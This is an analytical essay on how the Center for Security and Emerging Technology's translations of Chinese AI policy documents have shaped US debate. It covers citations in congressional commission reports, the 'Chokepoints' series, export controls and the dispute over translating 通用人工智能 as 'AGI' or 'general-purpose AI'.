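# The influence of CSET's Chinese-language translations on Western debate about China and AI

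## What the CSET translation archive is and how it works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Besides its own studies of artificial intelligence, computer chips and biotechnology, it publishes English translations of foreign documents about technology. Most of these are Chinese, and most come from the state or bodies close to it. They include five-year plans, draft regulations, technical standards, think-tank reports and, occasionally, speeches or press articles. Many people who argue in English about China's AI policy cannot read the originals, so they depend on translations from a fairly small number of organisations, including CSET. Measuring how far CSET's translations have influenced what Western officials and researchers believe about Chinese AI is harder than counting how often those people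 cite them.

CSET opened in 2019. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the organisation's purpose as informing "high-stakes decisions" through analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. The decision-makers mentioned in the report are mainly American legislators, officials and military leaders. Philanthropy funds the work. The largest donor in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) is Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, listed at $10 million or more. The Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation are in the band below. The largest gifts made in 2025 came from Craig Falls and Google.org. The chipmaker Nvidia, which has a stake in the debate over export controls, gave between $1,000 and $14,999, which is too little to raise suspicions about the translations. Neither donor list shows how much of the money goes to translation.

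Ben Murphy, CSET's Translation Manager, edits the translations. His staff biography, CSET's *Ben Murphy*, lists a 14-year career at the Central Intelligence Agency, where he worked as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor, project manager and translation manager. He has a master's degree in East Asian studies from Harvard, speaks fluent Mandarin and has studied in Taiwan and mainland China. CSET also has a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese technical and security terms. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, announced the glossary's public release and said he had urged Murphy for years to share it.

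CSET gives only rough figures for the size of the archive, such as the "dozens of translations" it reports for 2024, but its file numbers allow a better estimate. A translation from January 2025 is numbered 618 and one from February 2026 is numbered 660, so the archive probably holds more than 600 items and grows by about forty a year, provided that CSET numbers its files in sequence without large gaps. CSET has been translating documents since at least December 2019, as its *Translation Snapshot* (2023) on Chinese AI white papers includes a market research report that it translated on the 18th of that month. Chinese is the main source language, but CSET has also covered Russian AI policy, and in November 2025 it translated one of its own blog posts, on controlling misbehaving AI agents, into Chinese.

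### From a Chinese news site to an English PDF

An interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu shows how the archive works. Zhu is dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. On 11 January 2025 he gave a keynote speech at a university forum and spoke to Economic View, an online financial news outlet, which ran an article by Yuan Yuan the next day. Zhu complained that the United States profits from the story that big data, computing power and chips are barriers no other country can overcome. He thought China should look for its own route, with less data and more attention to algorithms.

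The English version, Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), is dated 29 January, seventeen days after the Chinese. It lists a contractor, Etcetera Language Group, as translator and Murphy as editor, as does a much longer Communist Party document that CSET published a year later. CSET refers elsewhere to its "in-house translation team", but for at least these two documents the contractor drafted the translation and Murphy edited it in-house.

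CSET's translation opens with a page of preliminaries before it gets to Zhu. A two-sentence summary comes first, followed by the title in both languages and a note on the source. According to the note, Economic View belongs to China News Service, a state-run agency that writes for Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, the diaspora and foreigners with connections to China. A reader who takes this in will treat the article as press coverage of one professor's views, aimed partly at people outside the mainland, and not as government policy. Next come links to the Chinese page and an archived copy, so anyone can check the English against the Chinese even if the outlet takes the original down.

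In the text, the translator leaves Chinese characters in brackets after phrases that could have been translated differently. For example, "dog-eat-dog" competition is followed by 内卷, which other translators often render as "involution". One of the two footnotes explains "self-media", the Chinese name for news accounts that individuals run on social media. In the other, the translator defends translating 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI" when "artificial general intelligence" was also possible, a choice that bears directly on the dispute over whether China is in an AI race.

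English readers get Zhu's views indirectly. A journalist summarized an interview with him, a contractor translated that summary, and CSET added a summary of its own. The web page, CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, has only CSET's summary and the opening paragraphs of the translation, with the rest in a PDF. The opening paragraphs discuss American dominance of the AI narrative. Zhu's criticism of Chinese companies, which he thinks rushed out imitative models in 2023 and wasted resources, comes later, and a hurried reader will miss it.

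The party document is the Central Committee's October 2025 proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030. The state news agency Xinhua released an English version on the same day as the Chinese, but CSET made its own. Murphy thought Xinhua's version "glosses over much of the nuance" of the Chinese, as he explains in the first footnote of CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). CSET's version has long notes on party vocabulary. One concerns 强国 (qiangguo), literally "strong nation", which CSET translates as "world power" where it refers to geopolitics in general and as "powerhouse" in compounds such as "manufacturing powerhouse". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the final plan, Mei Danowski, who writes on Chinese cybersecurity, translated the same word as "superpower" and listed five kinds that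 China is trying to become, including a cyber superpower and a manufacturing superpower. Neither choice is a mistake, but American readers will probably find "superpower" more alarming than "powerhouse".

Some errors also survive editing. CSET's summary places the proposal at the party's Fifth Plenum, but the translated text correctly gives the Fourth. CSET repeats the error on the web page, in the paragraph that nearly every visitor will read.

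### What CSET chooses to translate

Readers can request a document through a public form, which CSET links to at the foot of its Translation Snapshots. These short posts group translations on one theme, summarise each and link to the full texts. The Snapshots include neither a figure for how many translations begin with a request nor a written selection rule, so readers have to infer the policy from the translations CSET publishes.

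CSET mainly translates Chinese government documents. In July 2026 its newest translations included a plan for the electronics industry, a draft policy on datasets for training AI, a plan for AI in education and a list of 67 technologies the government wants commercialised. Some translations follow the news closely. By September CSET had added a press release in which the Chinese government rejects American accusations of distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the answers of another. CSET also translates older documents, and late in 2025 it translated one of China's earliest national AI industrial policies, presumably to fill a gap.

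How quickly CSET publishes translations varies widely. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) on the 14th Five-Year Plan and its offshoots lists dates for each document. The plan itself took two months in 2021, and a plan for agriculture took 23 days in 2025. A plan for transport technology appeared in Chinese in January 2022 but in translation only in May 2023, so a reader who relied on CSET alone would have learned of that policy nearly sixteen months late.

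The Snapshots also contain more judgement than the translations do. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) on safety standards for generative AI introduces five documents as reflecting the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. This may well be right, but it is CSET's analysis, so an author who quotes it is quoting an American think tank rather than a Chinese standard.

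The choice of texts may matter more than how they are worded in translation. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examines 335 Chinese texts and their English versions in Interpret: China, an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It attributes the ideological effect less to departures from the Chinese than to "translation-as-curation", its term for choosing and presenting texts. CSET's holdings differ from those of CSIS, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who reads forty faithful translations a year, most of them of government plans, will get the impression that such plans are very prominent in China.

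### Other English versions

DigiChina, a translation and analysis project now at Stanford University, translated the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan into English in 2017, two years before CSET existed. The plan, which aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, is perhaps the best-known Chinese AI document in the West, and CSET had no part in any alarm it caused at the time. The two organisations are on good terms. Murphy contributed to DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, where he read the plan's emphasis on companies as a tacit admission that China still struggles to move discoveries from state universities into industry.

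The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes a different approach in his weekly newsletter, ChinAI. He told the McKinsey Global Institute in an interview that it usually has a full translation of an article, white paper or blog post by a Chinese writer on AI. Much of this is journalism and comment, such as *In ten years, China will be fully AI-ized* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet Synced. Ding calls his translations informal and puts them in open Google Docs.

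The approach of CSIS's Interpret: China is closer to CSET's. Ken Moriyasu reported in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears* (2023) that the project had 200 translations and was modeled on the American effort to understand the Soviet leadership during the Cold War. It also publishes commentary by outside specialists, such as *Chinese Assessments of AI* by Arcesati and Creemers, while CSET mostly adds only a summary and notes. CSIS acknowledges on its site that translation "often requires subjective judgments" and asks readers to report errors. The Center for Strategic Translation also translates documents, and annotates them for readers who aren't specialists in Chinese politics.

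Many others now translate Chinese policy documents into English, as the 15th Five-Year Plan shows. CSET published its translation of the party's proposal for the plan three and a half months after the Chinese text came out. English readers also had Xinhua's version and an unofficial one in a Geopolitechs newsletter post, *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. China's legislature approved the final plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The final plan has about 80,000 characters, according to Bert Hofman's *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). EUCLERA, an EU-funded project on Chinese legal reform, published one English version, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published another, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, with the Chinese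 beside the English and the credit line "Translated/formatted by Claude Cowork", which is Anthropic's AI.

It is unclear whether CSET translated the final plan as well as the proposal. The recent publications it listed in July and September 2026 do not include a translation of the final plan, though one could have come out in the spring.

Ding had already raised this question in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, an issue built around a Chinese article on the subject. English versions of a plan like this are no longer scarce, but CSET can still add consistent terminology, notes and an account of where the document came from. Scoop.it's *AI can make China's political language sound more threatening, scholar warns* (2026), a repost of a news story, reports a related concern from Li Yan of Xi'an Fanyi University. Li argues that human translators should refine AI translations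 of Chinese policy, because literal ones could sound more menacing abroad than Beijing intends. As a professor at a university that specialises in translation, Li might be expected to favour human translators. The case of the five superpowers suggests that the danger is real, but that human translators can cause it too.

### Three tests of influence

The claim that a CSET translation influenced someone can mean several things. The weakest is that a writer cited the translation, which is easy to check. CSET tracks such citations itself. Murphy's staff page, for instance, lists a Medium article about the 14th Five-Year Plan that cited a CSET translation.

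To say that a writer's argument depended on the translation is a stronger claim. If the writer reads Chinese, or could have taken the same passage from Xinhua or DigiChina, then citing CSET was a convenience and the argument would stand without it. If CSET's translation was the only English text the writer had, and the conclusion rests on what the document contains, then the argument does depend on the translation. It depends on it even more if the conclusion rests on a phrase that another translator would have put differently.

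The strongest claim is that the translation led an official, a legislature or a company to do something it would not otherwise have done. Evidence for this has to come from the decision-makers or their records, such as the stated reasons for a rule, a memo or testimony. Even then, the translation is usually one of many influences, including intelligence reports, lobbying and in-person briefings by CSET staff.

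A citation shows only that the author referred to the text. The author may have reached the conclusion first and then looked for a quotation, or may have copied the footnote from another report. A translation can also have influence without being cited, since an official can read it, change course and never mention it.

Citation counts can also mislead because CSET's translations are easy to confuse with its research. CSET's 2024 annual report lists among its successes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, cited CSET's research in a report to Congress, but this is not evidence about the translations. "Chokepoints", Murphy's 2022 report, presents a Chinese newspaper's articles on 35 technologies that China had to import. It is part translation and part research, so anyone counting citations of it has to work out whether each citation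 is to the Chinese articles or to Murphy's account of them.

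## Use in reports to Congress and in the export control debate

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to study how the economic relationship with China affects American security. The Commission holds hearings, collects written testimony from experts and sends Congress a report every November with nonbinding recommendations. It has no power over export controls, the government's limits on selling goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department writes most of those, including the October 2022 rules that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commission cites a source for almost every sentence in its reports, so readers can see what its staff took from CSET.

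### Endnotes in the 2024 report

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the technology chapter of the Commission's 2024 report, has more than 600 endnotes. Four of the first 76 cite a CSET translation or a report that Murphy wrote or co-wrote.

Only one of the four, note 64, is labelled as a CSET translation. It cites page 135 of the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, and an article in the state newspaper China Daily to support the statement that both countries regard AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced batteries as key industries of the future. This is undisputed, and any English version of the plan would have supported it. The next sentence makes the more pointed claim that China sees these technologies as integral to strengthening its national defence. For this, note 65 cites three press articles and the same page of the plan, marked only "Translation". The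 date is again given as 13 May 2021, two months after the plan appeared in Chinese, so the Commission was probably using CSET's version there too.

The Commission's most contentious claim about the plan is that it emphasises obtaining foreign technology through routes that remain open, such as research partnerships, research centres abroad and incentives for skilled people to work in China. The endnote cites a Congressional Research Service briefing from January 2021 and a newspaper explainer from November 2020, both of which appeared before China published the plan in March 2021. The Commission cited a complete English text of the plan for a platitude, but not for this claim, which bears most directly on export controls.

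The Commission also reads Chinese documents without CSET's help, though not always well. The first endnote translates a Xinhua headline that names Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, two of the seven members of the party's top leadership body. The Commission's translation gives their names as "Cai Qiding" and "Xue Xiang". Translation software can easily make this mistake, because Chinese has no spaces between names, but a person who follows Chinese politics would have caught it. The error does not affect the Commission's argument, though it suggests that the staff often use machine translation when they do not have an edited one.

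The other three endnotes cite CSET research, including *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), which Murphy wrote with Ngor Luong and Zachary Arnold. Guidance funds mix state money with private investment to steer capital towards industries such as AI. The Commission describes what Beijing wants from the funds and then quotes the paper's finding that most "fail to live up to their ambitions", for reasons including unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. Here the argument does depend on CSET, because without the quotation a reader would think that the funds work as intended. But the researchers drew that finding from many Chinese sources, and a translation of any one of them would not have supplied it.

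*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Murphy, examines how the Chinese military buys and uses AI. The Commission cites one page of it, along with Luong's testimony and other work, for the statement that Beijing is investing in AI partly to "leapfrog" the United States militarily. The statement does not depend on that citation. CSET says that its research on Chinese military procurement informed congressional oversight of chip exports. That would be a bigger effect than any of these endnotes can show, but it would come from CSET's analysis of procurement rather than from the translation archive.

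The fourth work, Murphy's "Chokepoints", has a longer history, told below.

The Commission again used CSET's research when discussing chips, the subject of the export controls. It quotes a CSET analysis of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, which found that better hardware accounted for only 75 per cent of the theoretical improvement over the previous version. The chapter's recommendations, including one for a government programme to build artificial general intelligence, have no endnotes, so readers cannot trace them to a particular translation.

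### A staff paper and a witness

The Commission's staff drew more heavily on the archive in March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) argued that American export controls address only half of China's AI strategy. In the first loop, Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download and adapt, and wide use leads to faster improvement. In the second, factories and robotics companies use small, cheap models, which produces industrial data for training better ones. Export controls restrict the chips needed to train the largest models, but a small model that inspects parts in a Guangdong factory needs much less computing power. On this view, the controls could succeed in restricting those chips and still leave China ahead in industrial AI.

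Luong, who also wrote about guidance funds with Murphy, worked at CSET when she testified to the Commission in February 2024 and had joined the Commission's staff by the time she wrote this paper. She must have known the archive well, and habits from her time at CSET may explain some of the citations. The Commission published the paper as staff research, without necessarily endorsing its conclusions.

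She cites four CSET translations, in seven endnotes:

| Translated document | What Luong uses it for | Other sources in the endnote |
|---|---|---|
| State Council opinions on "AI+", August 2025 | China is integrating AI across its economy; the policy sets targets for science, industry, public services, governance and international cooperation | None for the targets |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, 2021 | Chinese companies built open-source AI projects, and the state continued to encourage open development | Several, including DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan |
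| Government opinions on data labelling, 2025 | China lacks good annotated data; the state promotes data sharing and funds open datasets | None for the lack of data |
| Interview with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, 2025 | Language models must interact with the physical world to develop an evolving model of it | None |

Three of the four translations are therefore the only source for at least one sentence. Luong infers a weakness from the data-labelling document, reasoning that good labelled data are probably scarce if Beijing is trying to build up a data-labelling industry. This inference depends on the policy's existence, not on CSET's wording. The AI+ opinions matter more to her argument because they help to show that Beijing wants the second loop. But most of the evidence for the loops themselves comes from elsewhere, including download figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers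 share models, and a paper by Nvidia researchers on small models.

Luong cites 14 documents directly in Chinese, four in CSET's English translations, two in DigiChina's and one in a translation posted on the internet forum LessWrong. Most of the translations she cites are CSET's, but she evidently could have worked from the originals. A count of CSET citations could easily miss two of the four, the data-labelling opinions and the Poo interview, because the endnotes list them under their Chinese authors and titles and only the web addresses identify CSET as the translator.

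CSET's own experts do not always use its translations. Andrew Lohn, who leads a CSET team working on AI and cybersecurity, cited none in his testimony to the Commission on 30 April 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026). He recommended more money for the Commerce Department bureau that tracks smuggled chips, and thought some way of verifying the chips' location was probably worth its drawbacks. He also argued that China's rules for AI developers reveal the party's fear of systems built around someone else's worldview. For this he cited an article from the International Bar Association, although CSET has translated a number of Chinese AI standards. He may simply have had the article to hand, but his testimony suggests that other witnesses can also discuss Chinese AI rules before the Commission without CSET's translations.

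### The 35 chokepoints

In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that depended on their chips. The same month Science and Technology Daily, a government newspaper, began the series that Murphy later presented in "Chokepoints". By July its 35 articles had covered subjects including special steels, aviation software and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

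Chinese leaders often complain that others control the country's "key and core technologies", but they seldom say which technologies or who controls them. The newspaper identified both, and its reporters asked academics and people in industry why China had failed to make each product and what would happen if the foreign suppliers stopped selling.

The series got little attention abroad until May 2022, when CSET published Murphy's report. It describes China as most dependent on high-end electronic components and specialised steel alloys, where one or a few companies in the United States and other democracies dominate the market. Murphy also relayed the newspaper's explanations that many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that universities made discoveries that never became products. According to CSET's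 *Summary of Chokepoints*, the articles asserted that losing access to these imports would disrupt vital Chinese industries, and that China was making progress in replacing many of the imports through its own research, reverse engineering and buying companies.

Press coverage focused mostly on the weaknesses described in the series. *Revealed*, in the technology news site The Register, called the series a rare admission of vulnerability. *What China Needs*, in the magazine The Wire China, described the articles as unusually candid, "although slightly dated".

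An American official could read the list as a guide to where export controls would hurt. If a few companies in friendly countries make a product and China cannot, their governments can withhold it. *Great Power Chokepoints*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, supports this reasoning for semiconductors. It concludes that the chokepoints will hold if governments enforce their controls strictly, and that sudden Chinese breakthroughs are unlikely. It considers the transfer of know-how to China through education, joint research and recruitment harder to stop.

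The same list can be read as a warning that China had already started to replace its imports. A newsletter post, *Checking China Chokeholds Chokepoints*, places the list among emergency measures that included a national system for protecting technology companies and a special project by the government's main science funder. Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* dates that funder's support for a team of expert advisers to April 2019, a few months after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer. Chinese officials had been working on the problem for about four years when Murphy's report reached English readers.

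Which reading is right depends on why a technology is on the list. If Chinese companies could buy it from domestic suppliers but prefer not to, an export ban gives those suppliers the customers they lacked, and with them the money and experience to improve. The ban does greater and longer-lasting damage when no Chinese company can make the product. Murphy's report contains evidence of both situations, so the number of technologies on the list, 35, is a poor measure of US leverage.

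Later evidence is also mixed. In 2024 the Commission wrote that export controls had undercut China's ability to buy or make high-end chips but had also spurred its domestic industry to develop faster. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in making the most advanced logic chips in volume. The United States loosened its controls on AI chips late in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the chips this made available, according to Lohn. Lohn argued that Beijing preferred to build up its own chipmakers even if that meant shortages, though Chinese companies were also smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. If he is right, the import-replacement reading has more support than it did in 2022, because the Chinese government has since turned down chips it could have imported.

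The Commission's 2024 chapter is the clearest example of anyone using "Chokepoints" after the October 2022 controls. The main text cites Murphy as one of several sources for a sentence saying that Xi Jinping and other leaders want to reduce reliance on chokepoint technologies. The other sources include two of Xi's own speeches, so the sentence does not need Murphy's support. The Commission does rely on Murphy in a footnote, where it observes, as he had, that Chinese leaders rarely specify the technologies, and cites his report for the newspaper's list as an exception. The Commission uses the list to explain why China wants self-sufficiency, and does not propose controlling any technology because it is on the list.

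The timing and content of the October 2022 controls are weak evidence that the list shaped them. Murphy's report came out five months before the controls, and both the list and the controls cover chipmaking equipment, but American officials already knew about lithography. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government had been withholding the most advanced machines from China since 2019. The word "chokepoint" is also weak evidence, because it was already common in English. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022) that August proposed a Supply Chain Chokepoints Task Force, but it would have studied global supply chains in critical technologies.

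Murphy has since remarked that recent Chinese plans contain little about acquiring foreign technology. This fits the view that Beijing now expects to be cut off and is planning accordingly. It fits less well with the Commission's description of the 14th Five-Year Plan, with its emphasis on research partnerships and centres abroad. Chinese officials may also still want the technology but have learned to leave it out of documents that Americans translate, a possibility that even accurate translations cannot confirm or rule out.

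### A tariff decision based on Chinese plans

Trade investigations are a promising place to look for a translation that changed a decision, because officials have to publish their reasons. In December 2025 the United States ruled that China's pursuit of dominance in semiconductors was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. The U.S. Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) imposed a new tariff on Chinese chips, set at zero until June 2027, when it will rise to a rate not yet announced. An existing 50 per cent tariff stayed in place.

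The ruling relies heavily on Chinese planning documents. The Trade Representative counted more than 100 central and local plans dealing with semiconductors over 25 years, with over 300 qualitative targets and 170 numerical ones. The last published targets for market share were 56 per cent of international sales and 80 per cent of sales within China. For anyone reading these plans in translation, the choice of English words could matter a good deal in deciding whether a passage counts as a target or only a hope.

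The notice cites no CSET translation, but it gives no source for any of the plans, so the missing citation is weak evidence about which versions the investigators read. Their conclusions are better evidence, and show that they did not take their view of Chinese companies from Murphy. The Trade Representative describes adherence to the plans' objectives as "effectively mandatory" and holds that Chinese companies have little discretion to ignore the targets. Murphy's report on the chokepoints, however, describes companies putting their brands and profits ahead of industrial policy, and the guidance funds study describes officials missing their own goals. The accounts may differ partly because the newspaper articles were seven years old by then and Xi had tightened the party's control over industry.

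It is unclear whether any of the Commerce Department's export control rules cites a CSET translation, or whether the officials who drafted them consulted one.

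## The translation of "AGI" and the argument over an AI race

American arguments for outpacing China in AI often assume that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Chinese officials use the term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), in which 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". A translator can render it as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI" for models that companies already sell, while AGI usually means something more ambitious. The same sentence in a Chinese plan can therefore read as a call to build AGI or as support for versatile software, depending on the translation.

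### CSET's choice in the Zhu interview

CSET's January 2025 translation of Yuan's article about Song-Chun Zhu uses "general purpose AI" instead of "AGI". In a footnote, the translator defends this choice by saying that Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI" rather than AI that resembles human cognition, "as AGI implies".

Zhu's article fits this rule poorly, though the translator did qualify it with "usually". Zhu thinks general AI must align with human logical thinking, handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on values instead of passively following data. His Tong Test, which is meant to measure progress towards general AI, borrows from developmental tests for human infants. This is closer to AI that resembles human cognition than to versatile software.

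The footnote also omits the possibility of an AI that outperforms people at every task while working nothing like a human mind. A Chinese official with no interest in imitating human cognition might still want such a system, and English readers would not see this in the translation "general purpose AI".

The title of CSET's translation errs in the opposite direction. It begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", but the Chinese title has no word for "race". It describes general AI as a technological competition and, even more, a struggle to control the narrative. The translator probably added "The Race to" for smoother English, and Zhu does want China to seize the initiative, but he also warns against "rashly rushing to and fro according to foreign narratives". Someone who reads only the English title would think the goal milder and the rivalry stronger than Zhu describes.

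### A clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 encourages innovation in several AI technologies, including agents and robotics, and then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径. This could be either of the following:

- "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence"
- "explore development paths for general-purpose AI"

Readers of the first version would conclude that the Chinese leadership has tentatively adopted Silicon Valley's goal, while readers of the second would take the clause for ordinary industrial policy, if they noticed it at all.

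Elsewhere, the plan calls for both general-purpose large models and models for particular industries, according to the newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Chinese companies already make general-purpose models, so nobody needs to explore paths to them. So the planners probably meant something more capable than the chatbots of early 2026, though not necessarily something at or above the human level.

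Specialists chose different translations. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote "artificial general intelligence", while the writer Johanna Costigan preferred "general-purpose AI" because American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. CSET's footnote gives almost the same reason, but Costigan does not cite CSET and could easily have reached the view independently. In *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the consultancy Trivium China translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" and called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Whether it was the first also depends on the translation, since the same Chinese term appears in the 2017 AI plan.

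They disagree much less about what the clause commits China to. Costigan describes the approach as restrained and notes that the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, does not mention the term. Trivium China and the newsletter both read "explore" as a hedge, and that verb shaped these readings of the commitment more than the term itself did.

On LessWrong, an internet forum with many members who worry about AI risk, the dispute was about the term translated as "AGI". The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quoted the clause in Chinese and English and called it concerning. The poster also inferred that planners who gave AGI less than half a sentence probably did not understand what it would mean. A commenter objected that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. The poster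 conceded that this "certainly changes things", but later argued that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Priorities in a five-year plan usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, the poster said, so this clause would commit state resources. The commenter replied that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous" and could refer to something like AGI, but that a machine translation was not enough evidence to decide.

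The argument about promotions is the better of the author's two because it does not depend on the English wording. But it only shows that provincial leaders will take the clause seriously, and a leader who wants promotion could satisfy the clause by opening a robotics institute. Neither side cited CSET's footnote, which would have supported the commenter's objection.

### CSET's analysts and CSET's footnote

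The footnote cites the first three pages of a 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Advanced AI Research*, for its account of Chinese usage. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese science at CSET. The team examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that 通用人工智能 refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it, or exceed it "in some or all domains". They accepted "artificial general intelligence" as a recognised translation but preferred "general AI". In their view, the Chinese term avoids the assumption that a machine must have human-like general intelligence, because it puts "general" before "artificial intelligence".

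The footnote reports this accurately but omits the reason Hannas and colleagues gave for caring about the word. They feared that analysts who pictured AGI in human terms would overlook Chinese research that took another route, and they expected the results of that research to be as consequential as human-level AI. They dropped "AGI" as part of this warning, and a reader who sees only the footnote will probably find their definition reassuring.

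The two analysts have since moved further from the footnote. Their 2023 study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, treats "broadly capable artificial intelligence" and AGI as the same thing, and dates China's intention to build it to the 2017 plan. They looked at scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but enough concerned possible precursors of AGI for the analysts to judge China's claims genuine. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* describes the pursuit of broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy". The study's subtitle contains "General Purpose AI", so CSET was using both translations for the same goal.

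In January 2025, the month of the Zhu translation, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) defined general AI in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* as the point where computers match or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. By the time Mercy Kuo interviewed them for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, they had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They told Kuo, more bluntly, that both sides have the same endgame in mind.

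The interview also weakens their earlier argument from word order. They explained that the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese name for the same concept as AGI. Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term, preferred the Chinese order but kept "AGI" because people might misread "GAI". If so, the word order reveals little about how Chinese and American ambitions differ.

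CSET has published both a footnote that separates the two concepts and research by its own analysts that treats them as the same. The analysts have the better evidence about scientists, since a scientist who adds "AGI" in brackets makes the meaning clear. But officials may use the term more loosely, and the clause in the Five-Year Plan does not add "AGI" in brackets.

### The case for a state AGI programme

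Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that AGI is government policy. Its best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. The institute's task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The translation hardly matters for this one laboratory, because the description of its work makes the ambition clear. In 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures that included exploring new paths to 通用人工智能 through robotics and brain-inspired systems.

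Other items on the Jamestown Foundation's list are evidence against its translation. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for innovative applications of 通用人工智能, and more than 120 companies took part. A similar contest in Anhui province drew over 300 teams. If the term meant human-level AI, hundreds of teams could hardly have been applying it in 2023. In these local programmes it must mean something like general-purpose AI, and translating it as "AGI" throughout makes the national effort look larger and more focused on one goal than it was.

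The argument is also weak where the term "AGI" is missing, because almost any call for scientific breakthroughs could be read as implying AGI ambitions. According to the argument, Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions", although Xi did not use the term, and a speech in April 2025 amounted to tacit endorsement.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing risks. Fynn Heide of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, took this as a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide acknowledged three possible translations of the term and quoted a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning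 capability". The definition doesn't measure the system against humans, but it requires more than the chatbots of 2023 could offer, so neither of the usual translations quite fits.

Company leaders sometimes use the English abbreviations, so translators do not have to interpret a Chinese term. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and he used the Latin letters "AGI" and "ASI" for the two. This is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, or at least of what it wants investors to hear, but it does not show whether the state shares the goal.

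### The case that adoption comes first

Many analysts think Beijing cares more about getting AI into factories, offices and public services than about building AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) bases this argument on the same April 2025 speech by Xi that the Jamestown Foundation cites. The official headline called for an "application-oriented approach", and Xi talked about industrial upgrading, data, government procurement and education. Rinehart also cites a report that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal. The Wire China concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that the 15th Five-Year Plan emphasises wide deployment rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier.

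Rinehart read Xi's speech in a translation by Bill Bishop, who writes the Sinocism newsletter. CSET also translated the official account, but its version would not have settled whether Rinehart or the Jamestown Foundation had picked the sentences that reveal Xi's priorities. The text contains both Xi's instruction to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, which Jamestown quotes, and the passages on industry, which Rinehart quotes.

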